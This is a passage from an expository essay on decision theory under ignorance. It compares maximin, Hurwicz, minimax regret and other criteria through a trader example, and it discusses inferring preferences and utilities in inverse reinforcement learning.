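An agent that satisfies symmetry and strict dominance cannot pass all three. As the argument about weak dominance showed, symmetry and duplication make (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) equally good. Column linearity allows us to subtract the 1 that both acts yield in the third state, so (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) are also equally good. An extra 1 in the second state therefore adds no value, whatever the other payoffs are (by column linearity), and the same is true of the other states (by symmetry). Then (1, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 0), which is as good as (1, 0, 0), which is as good as (0, 0, 0), and this contradicts strict dominance.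 The chain assumes that comparisons made on different menus can be combined, which does not hold under minimax regret.

### Five choices

The observer can now present the trader with the changes one at a time. In choice 3, the new act is selling umbrellas, *k* = (0, 9).

| Choice | Acts | What changed from choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f* = (10, 0), *g* = (4, 4) | |
| 2 | *f* = (10, 0, 0), *g* = (4, 4, 4) | The wet state appears twice |
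| 3 | *f* = (10, 0), *g* = (4, 4), *k* = (0, 9) | Umbrellas join the menu |
| 4 | *f* = (10, 20), *g* = (4, 24) | Both acts gain 20 on a wet day |
| 5 | (10, 0, 0) or (9, 9, 0) | A new problem with three states |

For the first four choices, the criteria predict the following.

| Criterion | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | *f* | *g* | *f* | *f* |
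| Minimax regret | *f* | *f* | *g* | *f* |
| Maximin | *g* | *g* | *g* | *f* |
| Maximax | *f* | *f* | *f* | *g* |
| Hurwicz, *h* between 0.4 and 0.6 | *f* | *f* | *f* | *f* |
| Fixed prior near ½ | *f* | *f* | *f* | *f* |

The principle of insufficient reason picks ice cream over newspapers, because ice cream averages 5 and newspapers 4. If the wet state is listed twice, ice cream's average drops to 3⅓ and the principle picks newspapers. Umbrellas average 4.5, and the gift of 20 raises both averages by 10, so the principle picks ice cream in choices 3 and 4.

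Under minimax regret, the trader picks ice cream in choice 1 because it can fall short of the best result by at most 4, while newspapers can fall short by 6. Adding umbrellas raises the best wet-day result from 4 to 9. Ice cream can then fall short by 9 and umbrellas by 10, but newspapers still by only 6, so the trader switches to newspapers.

A maximin trader switches from newspapers to ice cream when the gift is added, because the gift makes the dry day the worse one and ice cream earns more on a dry day. A maximax trader switches from ice cream to newspapers, because the best possible total, including the gift, is 24 with newspapers and 20 with ice cream.

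Under the Hurwicz criterion, the trader chooses ice cream in choices 1 to 3 when 10*h* > 4, or *h* > 0.4. In choice 4, ice cream scores 10 + 10*h* and the alternative scores 4 + 20*h*, so the trader chooses ice cream when *h* is below 0.6. The four choices are therefore the same as under maximin when *h* is below 0.4, and the same as under maximax when *h* is above 0.6. Adjusting the payoff of newspapers until the trader is indifferent would locate *h* more precisely.

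An agent who gives a dry day probability *p* picks ice cream in choices 1, 2 and 4 when *p* exceeds 0.4. Choice 3 also requires 10*p* > 9(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 9/19, or about 0.47. These choices can't distinguish an agent with such a prior from one who uses a middling *h*. With only two states, each option has only a best and a worst outcome, so a weight of *h* on the better one can look like a probability.

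Choice 5, between (10, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 0), has a middle outcome. The Hurwicz criterion scores them 10*h* and 9*h*, so an agent who uses it takes (10, 0, 0) for any *h* above zero. An expected-utility agent with a prior of (½, ¼, ¼) takes (9, 9, 0), because it is worth 6.75 and (10, 0, 0) is worth only 5. Expected utility could still explain a choice of (10, 0, 0), but only with a prior that makes the second state less than a ninth as likely as the first.

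A Hurwicz agent with *h* = ½ passes choice 4 but fails another pair of choices, so passing choice 4 is weak evidence that an agent's criterion satisfies column linearity. In the new pair, the observer offers (10, 0, 0) or (4, 4, 0), then adds 10 to both acts in the third state, which gives (10, 0, 10) or (4, 4, 10). The Hurwicz scores are 10*h* and 4*h* before the change, and 10*h* and 4 + 6*h* after it, so every Hurwicz agent with *h* strictly between 0 and 1 switches from strictly preferring the first act to strictly preferring the second. No prior can produce this switch, because the third state cancels out of the expected utility comparison.

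Choice 3 also tests expected utility directly. A fair coin toss between ice cream and umbrellas is worth 5 on a dry day and 4.5 on a wet one, more than newspapers in either case. By the theorem on mixtures, no prior therefore makes newspapers the best choice from that menu. The coin toss also complicates the test, because the predicted choice of newspapers assumes that the trader doesn't randomise. A maximin trader who could commit to a random choice would sell ice cream with probability 9/19 and umbrellas otherwise, which is worth about 4.7 in either weather.

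### Equal probabilities and the list of states

An ignorant agent whose choices satisfy column linearity and symmetry must value each act at its average. By symmetry, (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equally good. Adding 5 to both acts in the first state gives (10, 0) and (5, 5), which by column linearity are also equally good. So ice cream, (10, 0), is worth a sure 5, its average, and the same steps work for any other act. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) states Milnor's general result that an agent follows the principle of insufficient reason if its choices are consistent across menus and satisfy symmetry, strict dominance and column linearity.

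The drawback of averaging is that splitting one scenario into two can change the choice. Denœux shows this with the stock investor from earlier. Over three economic scenarios, one stock pays 22, 76 and 25, an average of 41, and another pays 49, 70 and 2, an average of about 40.3, so the investor buys the first. If the first scenario is split according to whether there is life on Mars, the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, and the investor buys the second stock instead. On learning that Mars is lifeless, the investor would go back to the first stock, although neither company has any business there.

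Defenders reply, as they do about the rotten egg, that the agent must choose the list of states carefully. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) instead give an account of complete ignorance that doesn't presuppose a fixed list. In their view, the subjective-probability framework can express complete ignorance only by equal probabilities, which require a list.

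The objection has less force against a fixed prior. An agent who already gives the first scenario probability ⅓ can divide that third between a living and a lifeless Mars without changing any decision. But if the agent arrived at ⅓ by counting scenarios, the objection applies to the prior itself, because it depends on how the scenarios were listed.

Switching to newspapers in choice 2 is good evidence that a trader follows insufficient reason, but a trader who doesn't switch may also follow it and just describe the weather differently from the observer. For example, a trader who follows the principle but pays no attention to boats still works with two states, "dry" and "wet", and so sells ice cream.

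### Why only the best and worst outcomes matter

Suppose the agent gives up column linearity but keeps duplication, consistency across menus, symmetry, and the mild form of dominance that allows ties. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that its choices can then depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each act.

1. Put all six rearrangements of (10, 3, 0) on one menu. Relabelling the states can turn any of them into any other while the menu as a whole stays the same. By symmetry, either all six are best or none is, and some act must be best. So all six tie, and consistency across menus carries the tie over to every other menu. It no longer matters in which state each outcome occurs.
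2. Symmetry and duplication make (10, 0, 0) tie with (10, 10, 0), by the same steps that made (0, 0, 1) tie with (0, 1, 1).
3. The act (10, 3, 0) does at least as well as (10, 0, 0) in every state, and no better than (10, 10, 0) in any. Since those two tie, (10, 3, 0) ties with both.

The acts would still tie if the middle outcome were 9.9 or 0.1. With more states, the agent repeats more columns, and all acts with a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of 0 tie.

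The theorem allows many criteria. Each must rank acts by their best and worst outcomes alone, and raising either outcome can never make an act worse. Within those limits, a criterion can trade off the two outcomes in any way, and could be more cautious for large stakes than for small ones. Milnor's continuity and linearity axioms leave only the Hurwicz criterion. Continuity implies that some sure payoff *h* ties with an act whose best outcome is 1 and worst outcome is 0. Linearity preserves the tie when we multiply the payoffs on both sides by *M* − *m* and add *m*. An act with best outcome *M* and worst outcome *m* therefore ties with a sure payoff of *hM* + (1 − *h*)*m*, which is the value the Hurwicz criterion assigns it.

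One more axiom, *convexity*, reduces the Hurwicz family to maximin. It requires that if two acts tie, a fair coin toss between them is at least as good as either. The acts (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie, and a toss between them has expected payoffs (0, 5, 5). So an act with a best outcome of 5 must be at least as good as one with a best outcome of 10. Repeating the argument lowers the 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. In the limit, the best outcome gets no weight, so acts are ranked by their worst outcome.

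All this relies on being able to rearrange outcomes. Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that this is not always possible. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Rearranging (0, 20) would require earning 20 in a recession, so symmetry does not apply. The firm could ignore the recession and maximise its worst result in a boom, and this rule would satisfy every axiom that Milnor used for maximin. Yet it ranks (0, 20) above (1, 10), while maximin ranks them the other way round. Puppe and Schlag restore Milnor's result for maximin by assuming that the ranges of possible payoffs overlap and adding an axiom about mixing acts with a constant payoff.

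Some people, including Denœux, take the theorem as an argument for the Hurwicz criterion. Others take it as an argument against duplication, because no criterion in the family respects weak dominance. The blog post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* rejects duplication, as Gustafsson does, and proposes a replacement that sorts each act's outcomes from worst to best, gives each rank a weight, and adds up the weighted utilities. Equal weights give insufficient reason, and a weight of 1 on the worst rank gives maximin. If every weight is positive, the criterion respects weak dominance. In choice 5, an agent with positive weights takes (9, 9, 0) when the middle rank has more than a ninth of the weight of the best. Taking (9, 9, 0) therefore refutes the original Hurwicz criterion but not this version.

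Maskin replaces duplication with *independence of non-discriminating states*, a condition that closely resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. It lets an ignorant agent disregard any state in which all acts on the menu have the same outcome, so adding such a state should not change the choice. The resulting criterion depends on whether the agent's utilities are cardinal or only ordinal.

| What should not affect the choice | Cardinal utilities | Ordinal utilities |
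|---|---|---|
| Repeating a state | Hurwicz criterion | Maximin, if the agent is not always an optimist |
| Adding a state in which all acts agree | Insufficient reason | Leximin or its optimistic counterpart, leximax |

Every entry also assumes symmetry and consistency across menus. The lower row needs weak dominance, while the upper row needs only strict dominance. All the entries except leximin and leximax need continuity, and both cardinal entries also need linearity. (Maskin's statement of the theorem on insufficient reason omits linearity, but the proof uses it.) To prove the result on leximin, Maskin treats states as if they were people. An act then gives each person a utility, and symmetry becomes the requirement that everybody counts alike. Most of the proof then comes from a theorem about fair social choices by d'Aspremont and Gevers.

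The observer can test whether the trader's choices satisfy independence of non-discriminating states by adding a third state to choice 1, a festival that makes every act worth 10. The choice is then between ice cream at (10, 0, 10) and newspapers at (4, 4, 10). A Hurwicz trader with *h* = ½ switches from ice cream to newspapers, because newspapers now have the same best outcome as ice cream and still have the better worst outcome. A trader who follows insufficient reason stays with ice cream, which averages 6⅔ against 6 for newspapers.

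### How a change of menu reveals regret

Minimax regret satisfies duplication and column linearity but violates consistency across menus. It is equivalent to subtracting from every payoff the best payoff available in that state, then applying maximin. Choice 1 becomes (0, −4) against (−6, 0), so the trader picks ice cream. The subtraction cancels the gift in choice 4, but umbrellas change the amount the trader subtracts on a wet day. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) uses this subtraction, following a proof by the economist Jörg Stoye, to turn a family of menu-dependent rankings into a single ranking that doesn't depend on the menu.

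It follows that a new act can change the ranking of the old ones only if it beats them all in at least one state. Puppe and Schlag call this surviving condition *independence of never-uniquely-best alternatives*. If umbrellas yield *x* on a wet day, they don't affect the ranking of ice cream and newspapers while *x* is 4 or less. As *x* rises further, a minimax-regret trader sells ice cream until *x* = 6, newspapers from 6 to 14, and umbrellas beyond that. Under insufficient reason, the trader moves straight from ice cream to umbrellas at *x* = 10, and so does a Hurwicz trader with *h* above 0.4.

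The trader's temporary switch to newspapers is hard to explain in other ways. An expected-utility maximiser who took the offer of umbrellas as a hint that rain is likely would switch to umbrellas, since no probability of rain makes newspapers best when *x* = 9. A trader who likes middling options would choose newspapers too, but would have no reason to switch at 6 and 14.

Minimax regret can also lead to a cycle. Let *a* = (3, 1, 2), *b* = (1, 2, 3) and *c* = (2, 3, 1). Between *a* and *b*, the agent takes *a*, because *a* falls short by at most 1 and *b* can fall short by 2. For the same reason it takes *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. It would also give up 0.4 in every state to make each swap. Starting from *b*, it could trade its way to *a*, then *c*, then back to *b*, and end up 1.2 worse off in every state. An agent who foresaw all three offers could apply dominance to whole plans and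 refuse. If the agent lacks that foresight and makes all three swaps, the observer can conclude that its choices don't follow a single ranking of acts.

Chernoff considered this kind of dependence a very serious fault. In 1954 he described an agent who picks *d₃* from four strategies but switches to *d₂* when *d₄* is withdrawn, and wrote that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, observes that Chernoff gave no further argument. Binmore endorsed Chernoff's view, while Sen replied that one can't judge such an axiom without considering the context of the choice.

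Manski replies that consistency across menus matters only if violating it lowers welfare, and that minimax regret never requires the agent to choose a dominated act. The second claim holds because if *b* weakly dominates *a*, then *b*'s regret is no larger than *a*'s in any state, so *a* can't be the only act that minimises the largest regret.

This is correct for dominance by acts on the menu. It is less reassuring when the agent can't randomise, as the trader's newspapers show. A coin toss between ice cream and umbrellas does better than newspapers in both kinds of weather. If the trader can randomise, minimax regret never has them sell newspapers in choice 3. They sell ice cream with probability 10/19 and umbrellas otherwise. In choice 1 they sell ice cream with probability 0.6 and newspapers otherwise.

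Each of these random choices maximises expected utility under some prior, but the priors differ. Choice 1 requires the probability of a dry day to be 0.4, and choice 3 requires 9/19. The offer of umbrellas has changed the probability that the trader's choice requires, though the offer gives no information about the weather. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out more generally that the prior supporting a minimax-regret decision depends on the criterion and the available options, and isn't a belief the agent brings to the problem. They add that a decision maker who commits to a minimax-regret rule before seeing data may want to abandon it afterwards.

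Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses menu dependence, the failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, to define from behaviour alone when an agent perceives ambiguity. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a model by Hayashi, described by Puppe and Schlag, in which the agent has a set of priors and minimises the largest expected regret over that set. If the set contains one prior, the agent maximises expected utility, and adding an act to the menu never reverses a ranking. If it contains all priors, the agent follows minimax regret. So a reversal shows that the agent is using more than one prior.

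The inference depends on the agent caring about regret. A maximin trader who is just as ignorant of the weather sells newspapers whether or not selling umbrellas is also an option, so the absence of reversals doesn't prove that the trader has definite probabilities.

### Testing minimax regret on a finite set of choices

So far the observer has known the states and the payoffs. In *Coarse Revealed Preference*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2018) ask what remains testable when the observer sees only which act the agent takes from each of several menus, and can assume any states and utilities that fit those choices.

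For two acts *x* and *y*, let the regret *R(x, y)* be the most by which *y* beats *x* in any state. Under minimax regret, the agent takes the act whose largest regret against the rest of the menu is smallest. If the agent takes *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, the observer can infer that the larger of *R(y, x)* and *R(y, z)* exceeds both *R(x, y)* and *R(x, z)*, and so does the larger of *R(z, x)* and *R(z, y)*. The observer can't tell which regret in each pair is the larger, so the test is harder than an ordinary search for cycles.

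Hu and colleagues prove that the choices fit minimax regret exactly when the observer can rank all these *R* values so that every comparison holds. They also give a quick procedure for checking whether such a ranking exists.

1. List every *R* value that appears in the comparisons, and set aside those that belong to a chosen act in any of them. The values left over can be the largest.
2. Place those values at the top of the ranking, and delete every comparison in which one of them appears.
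3. Repeat with the comparisons that remain. If none remain, the data fit. If some remain but no value can go on top, minimax regret is refuted.

Their example of choices that refute minimax regret has four acts. The agent takes *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*}, but takes *y* when only *z* is missing and also when only *w* is missing. Withdrawing *z* makes *y* better than *x*, so *z* must give *y* its largest regret on the full menu, and this regret must exceed any that *x* has there. When only *w* is missing, *y* still has that large regret because *z* is available, so the agent should take *x*. Minimax regret therefore allows a switch to *y* in one of the two smaller menus, but not in both. A single strict reversal is enough to rule out any fixed ranking of the acts, including any ranking by expected utility.

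When the observer doesn't know the payoffs and is free to invent states, the test needs at least four acts to refute minimax regret. Choices from pairs can't refute it because it allows cycles. No pattern of single choices among three acts can refute it either, because whichever act the agent takes from the full menu, the observer can suppose that the other two have enormous regrets towards each other. In their proof, Hu and colleagues construct a separate state for every ordered pair of acts, which makes twelve states for four acts and lets them produce any ranking of the *R* values. When the observer knows the payoffs, a single choice can refute minimax regret. For example, a trader who can't randomise and still sells ice cream when umbrellas yield 9 on a wet day is not minimising the largest regret.

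## When do different criteria predict the same choices?

So far the observer has known the trader's utilities. Usually an observer knows only what each act pays in money and has to guess how much more the trader wants 10 coins than 4. The guess matters because a trader who chooses cautiously may be following a cautious criterion, or may be maximising expected utility and care little about coins beyond the first few.

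### Caution that comes from the utilities

Suppose ice cream earns 10 coins on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, while newspapers earn 4 coins in any weather. The trader gives each kind of weather probability ½ and maximises expected utility, with

$$u(x) = -e^{-ax},$$

where *x* is the number of coins and *a* is a positive constant. Each further coin adds less utility than the one before, and the additions shrink faster when *a* is larger. To compare the two acts, we can convert ice cream into its *certainty equivalent*, the sure number of coins that the trader likes exactly as much:

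$$CE = -\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{e^{-10a}+1}{2}.$$

| *a* | Certainty equivalent of ice cream | The trader sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.38 coins | Ice cream |
| 0.1 | 3.80 coins | Newspapers |
| 0.5 | 1.37 coins | Newspapers |
| 1 | 0.69 coins | Newspapers |
| 10 | 0.07 coins | Newspapers |

The switch comes at about *a* = 0.082. Above that value the trader sells newspapers, as a maximin trader does.

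As *a* grows, the certainty equivalent falls towards the worst outcome. With *n* equally likely states, it is at most (ln *n*)/*a* coins above it, because the worst state's term has weight 1/*n* in the average. So for large *a* the trader ranks acts by their worst outcomes whenever those differ. When they tie, the trader compares the second-worst outcomes, and so on, so the limiting rule is leximin.

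An observer therefore can't rule out expected utility from any finite list of choices in which maximin strictly favours the chosen act. If *a* is large enough, an expected-utility maximiser with equal probabilities makes all the same choices. If the payoffs in the five choices used earlier are coins, even *a* = 0.1 matches maximin in the first four. One of those four was the choice of newspapers when umbrellas were also on offer, which no prior could support when the payoffs were utilities.

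There is a second way to describe the same agent. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a known formula that turns exponential utility into a worst case over priors. In terms of coins, it is

$$CE = \min_{p'}\Big[\sum_s p'(s)\,x(s) + \frac{1}{a}\,D(p'\,\|\,p)\Big],$$

where *p* is the agent's prior, *p′* is any other prior, and the *relative entropy* *D* measures how far *p′* departs from *p*. The formula fits an agent who values every coin equally but imagines an opponent shifting the probabilities, and paying a fee for each shift. At *a* = 0.1 the opponent lowers the chance of a dry day from 0.5 to about 0.27. The average earnings from ice cream fall to 2.69 coins, the fee adds back 1.11, and the total is 3.80, as in the table. When *a* is very large the fee almost disappears, and the opponent can make the worst state nearly certain.

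Bets on the weather therefore can't show whether the trader gets little from extra coins or distrusts the probabilities. The two descriptions predict different choices only if the trader trusts some odds, such as those of tossing a coin they have inspected.

A curved utility function can't reproduce the choices of every criterion, though. The earlier test with (10, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0) showed that changing a payoff the two acts share can make a Hurwicz agent switch from one act to the other. This switch happens under any utility function that increases with money, and expected utility can't produce it with any of them. Maximin never produces such a strict switch, so it is much harder to distinguish from expected utility with a curved utility function.

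### Coincidences that remain when the utilities are known

Suppose the observer learns that the trader's utilities equal the numbers of coins. On a single menu, maximin can still look like pessimism about the weather, since a trader who expects rain also sells newspapers. A second menu can distinguish maximin from pessimism, as when the bookmaker offered opposite bets on two days. A maximin trader chooses the safe option both times, and no single prior supports both choices.

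Minimax regret and maximin predict the same choices whenever the best available outcome is the same in every state. Regret is then a constant minus the utility, so the act with the best worst outcome also has the smallest maximum regret. This condition is easy to meet when there are only two prizes.

Suppose that every act ends with the trader winning either 10 coins or nothing. We can set the utility of winning to 1 and of losing to 0, so the curvature of the trader's utility function no longer matters. The observer offers a choice between a bet that wins if tomorrow is dry and a lottery that wins with known probability *q*, and raises *q* until the trader takes the lottery. The table shows the value of *q* at which the trader switches, first with only these two options on the menu and then with a bet on wet weather added.

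| Criterion | One bet or the lottery | Both bets or the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Hurwicz | Above *h* | Above *h* |
| Insufficient reason | Above ½ | Above ½ |
| Minimax regret | Above ½ | Above 0 |
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | Above ½ | Above ½ |

Under minimax regret, the single bet can fall short of the best available option by as much as *q*, and the lottery by as much as 1 − *q*. These are equal when *q* = ½. When both bets are on the menu, one of them wins whatever the weather, so each bet can fall short by 1, while the lottery can fall short by only 1 − *q*. Minimax regret therefore predicts the same choices as insufficient reason on the smaller menu and the same choices as maximin on the larger one.

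A Hurwicz agent with *h* = ½ makes the same choices on both menus as an agent who follows insufficient reason. With three states, their valuations can differ. If the weather can be dry, drizzly or stormy, an agent who follows insufficient reason values a bet on dry weather at ⅓ and a bet on "dry or drizzly" at ⅔, while a Hurwicz agent values both at *h*.

Two-prize bets also solve the problem of the curved utility function. A trader who assigns equal probabilities prefers the single bet to the lottery when *q* is below ½, whatever the value of *a*, but a maximin trader takes the lottery at any *q* above zero. But these bets have no middle outcomes, so they can't show how the trader would weigh such outcomes.

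### Worst and best cases over a set of priors

Many agents know something about the states but not enough to settle on one prior. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* for them. Under this rule, an agent values an act at its lowest expected utility over a set *C* of priors, as in the subjective ranking described earlier. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) lists the six axioms behind the rule. One of them, uncertainty aversion, is the convexity idea that reduced the Hurwicz criterion to maximin.

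The *α-maxmin* rule also gives weight to the highest expected utility:

$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{p\in C} EU_p(f) + (1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C} EU_p(f).$$

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace the idea to Hurwicz. Here α is the weight on the worst case, so it corresponds to 1 − *h*. The rule is maxmin expected utility when α = 1, ordinary expected utility when *C* contains a single prior, and the Hurwicz criterion when *C* contains every prior.

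An observer who knows the utilities and assumes α = 1 can recover the set of priors. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) uses this uniqueness result from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Uniqueness can hold even when the agent's preferences vary at random and the observer records only how often the agent chooses each act. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites Lu's 2021 proof of this for maxmin expected utility and shows that uniqueness fails for some other theories of choice.

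When α is unknown, the observer can't in general separate it from the set. Suppose the trader's priors give a dry day any probability from *b* to *t*. If an act does better on a dry day, its worst case uses *b* and its best case uses *t*, so dry weather gets the weight α*b* + (1 − α)*t*. If the act does better on a wet day, dry weather gets the weight α*t* + (1 − α)*b*. With two states, these two numbers determine every choice. Their sum is *b* + *t*, which locates the middle of the range. Their difference is

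$$(2\alpha - 1)(t - b),$$

so the observer learns only the product of a term for the attitude and a term for the width of the range.

Suppose the trader values a bet on dry weather and a bet on wet weather at ¼ each. The two weights are then ¼ and ¾. Both α = 1 with a range from ¼ to ¾ and α = ¾ with a range from 0 to 1 fit these values. So does α = 0.9 with a range from about 0.19 to 0.81. The observer can infer that α is at least ¾, since the range can't be wider than 1, but further choices with these two states can't narrow it down. If α = ½, the two weights are equal whatever the range, and the trader acts like someone with a single prior in the middle of the range.

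Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, give an example with three states, where the second has a known probability of ⅓ and the other two share the remaining ⅔ in unknown proportions. An agent puts weight ½ on the worse of the two uncertain outcomes, ⅓ on the second state's outcome and ⅙ on the better uncertain outcome. These weights fit both α = ¾ with every prior the information allows and α = 1 with only the priors that give each uncertain state a probability between ⅙ and ½.

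Total ignorance removes this problem if it fixes the set as all priors. In the two-state case, *b* = 0 and *t* = 1, so the difference between the weights is 2α − 1. The trader who values each bet at ¼ must then have α = ¾, or *h* = ¼. However, the observer has to assume that the trader considers every prior. Someone with no information about the weather may still think that permanent rain is unlikely, and they would then have a narrower range and a larger α. Dembo and colleagues make a similar assumption when they take every prior compatible with the announced odds.

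Observing the trader's hesitation would help too. Bardier and colleagues study an agent who prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well in both the worst and the best case, and otherwise leaves them unranked. Such a trader can't rank a bet on dry weather against a lottery whose odds lie between *b* and *t*, so the lotteries that leave the trader undecided reveal the range. The trader may still choose when forced, and if those forced choices follow α-maxmin, they reveal α. Bardier and colleagues prove that α is unique whenever the original ranking leaves some acts unranked.

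The problem also arises with criteria that don't rely on the worst case. In the *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the agent calculates an act's expected utility under each prior, transforms the results with a second curved function, and averages them. Dembo and colleagues point out that greater caution about the priors then affects behaviour in much the same way as greater risk aversion. In the version that experimenters had fitted to the data, the ambiguity parameter and the scale of the utilities appear only as a product, so the choices can't determine them separately.

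### Separating goals from ways of choosing

All this assumes the observer knows roughly what the agent wants. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually by assuming the agent maximises expected reward, perhaps with random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption.

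Suppose we describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and reward function form a compatible pair if the planner, given *R*, produces the agent's observed policy. Even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because we can choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

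One could try to exclude such pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. They give three artificial pairs that fit any policy.

- The reward is always zero, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
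- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner *minimises* immediate reward.

These three artificial pairs are close to the simplest possible. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function generates the policy, and a short extra program can then turn that policy into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

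Another problem is that reversing both the goal and the planner can leave the predicted choices unchanged. If a trader wants money and is fairly good at getting it, the same behaviour fits a trader who wants to lose money and is correspondingly bad at losing it. The two explanations are nearly the same length. An assistant who believed the second and tried to help the trader lose money would do great harm.

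Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity does not exclude the artificial pairs, but they acknowledge that it remains a conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than those pairs. They support the conjecture informally, by noting that human biases take many specific forms and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The result also depends on the programming language, because the sensible explanation could have a very short name in an unusual language. They assume a language in which the few operations needed to build the artificial pairs are short.

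They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what the agent probably wants or how rational it is, and that behaviour alone can't supply these.

### What changes when the payoffs are known

The observer of the trader is in a better position, because a criterion is a kind of planner, a function from a table of payoffs to a choice. If the observer knows the payoffs and can change them, each choice reveals one value of this function. Switching to ice cream refutes a planner that always produces newspapers. The reversed explanation fails too, since the observer knows that the trader prefers more coins to fewer.

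A criterion is just a function from tables of utilities to choices, so an observer who saw a choice from every possible table would know the criterion completely. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the observer from learning the criterion in this case. But a finite number of choices is consistent with many functions, and the observer has to narrow them down with axioms such as symmetry or with a list of candidates.

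A smaller version of their problem returns if the observer knows the payoffs only in coins. The observed function then combines two unknown steps, from coins to utilities and from utilities to a choice. Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so a maximin trader's choices reveal nothing else about the utilities. If the trader instead follows the principle of insufficient reason, the observer also doesn't know which list of states the trader uses.

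One remedy is to measure the utilities first, using known odds. The observer offers the trader a fair coin toss between 10 coins and nothing, then looks for the guaranteed amount that the trader likes equally well.

| Sure amount equal to the toss | Utility of 4 coins, on a scale from 0 to 1 | What selling newspapers then shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 coins, with utility linear in coins | 0.40 | Rules out insufficient reason and minimax regret |
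| 3.8 coins, with exponential utility | 0.52 | Fits both, as well as maximin |

A single coin toss can't establish the shape of the whole utility function, so in practice the observer would vary the odds and the prizes. This would also reveal extreme curvature. With *a* = 0.1, the trader would rather have 7 coins for certain than a fair coin toss between nothing and a million, because a fair toss between nothing and a prize of any size is worth no more than 6.93 coins to the trader.

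The method assumes that the trader weights outcomes by their known probabilities, as expected utility requires. Someone with linear utility who gives the worse side of a fair toss a weight of 0.62 would also value the toss at 3.8 coins. The observer would then mistake this cautious weighting for a curved utility function. Two-prize bets partly avoid this problem because they compare unknown odds directly with known ones, without needing the utility of any amount in between.

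### Watching one agent in several environments

Often the observer can't ask such questions and has to learn from ordinary decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that hard decisions are more informative than easy ones. In its example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The losses from the four combinations of decision and truth reduce to a single number *c* between 0 and 1, the relative loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack. The loss from missing an attack is then 1 − *c*. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient when the probability of an attack is at least *c*.

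If the doctor sees patients with many different probabilities of being sick, an observer can find *c* by looking at where the decisions switch. The number of decisions the observer needs is proportional to 1/(*dε*), where *ε* is the error they will accept and *d* measures how common cases near the switch are. If every diagnosis is certain, any value of *c* fits, because all doctors treat the sick and send home the healthy. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the observer can often recover *c* when the doctor overlooks some of the evidence, as long as the doctor makes the best decisions they can with the rest.

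Their result requires that the observer and the doctor know the same probabilities and that the doctor minimizes expected cost. Suppose *c* is really 0.4 but the doctor follows maximin. Treating costs at most 0.4 and not treating costs up to 0.6, so the doctor treats everyone who might be having an attack. An observer who assumes expected cost would put *c* close to zero and conclude that the doctor hardly minds unnecessary treatment. If *c* rose to 0.6, the doctor would stop treating everyone whose diagnosis was uncertain, and the observer's estimate would jump to nearly 1.

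Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, address the assumption that the agent maximises expected reward. Citing Skalse and Abate (2024), they warn that a wrong model of behaviour can seriously distort the inferred reward function. They assume instead that the agent maximises the expected value of *U*(*G*), where *G* is the total reward collected and *U* is an unknown increasing function. If *U* is curved, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already collected. For example, someone who has 1,000 euros may give up a sure 50 for a chance of 150, but refuse the same gamble if they have nothing.

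In a test of this, 15 people from the researchers' laboratory described what they would do in a small five-step problem. Ten gave answers that depended on the money already collected, which a standard model can't explain unless it counts the running total as part of the situation. The sample is very small, and the participants only described their choices.

Even when an observer knows the rewards, the environment and everything the agent would do in it, many functions *U* usually remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases in which two of these functions lead to entirely different behaviour once the rewards or the probabilities of moving between situations change. Only one *U* remains if the observer sees the agent's optimal behaviour in every environment of a given size, provided that size is at least three situations, two actions and two steps.

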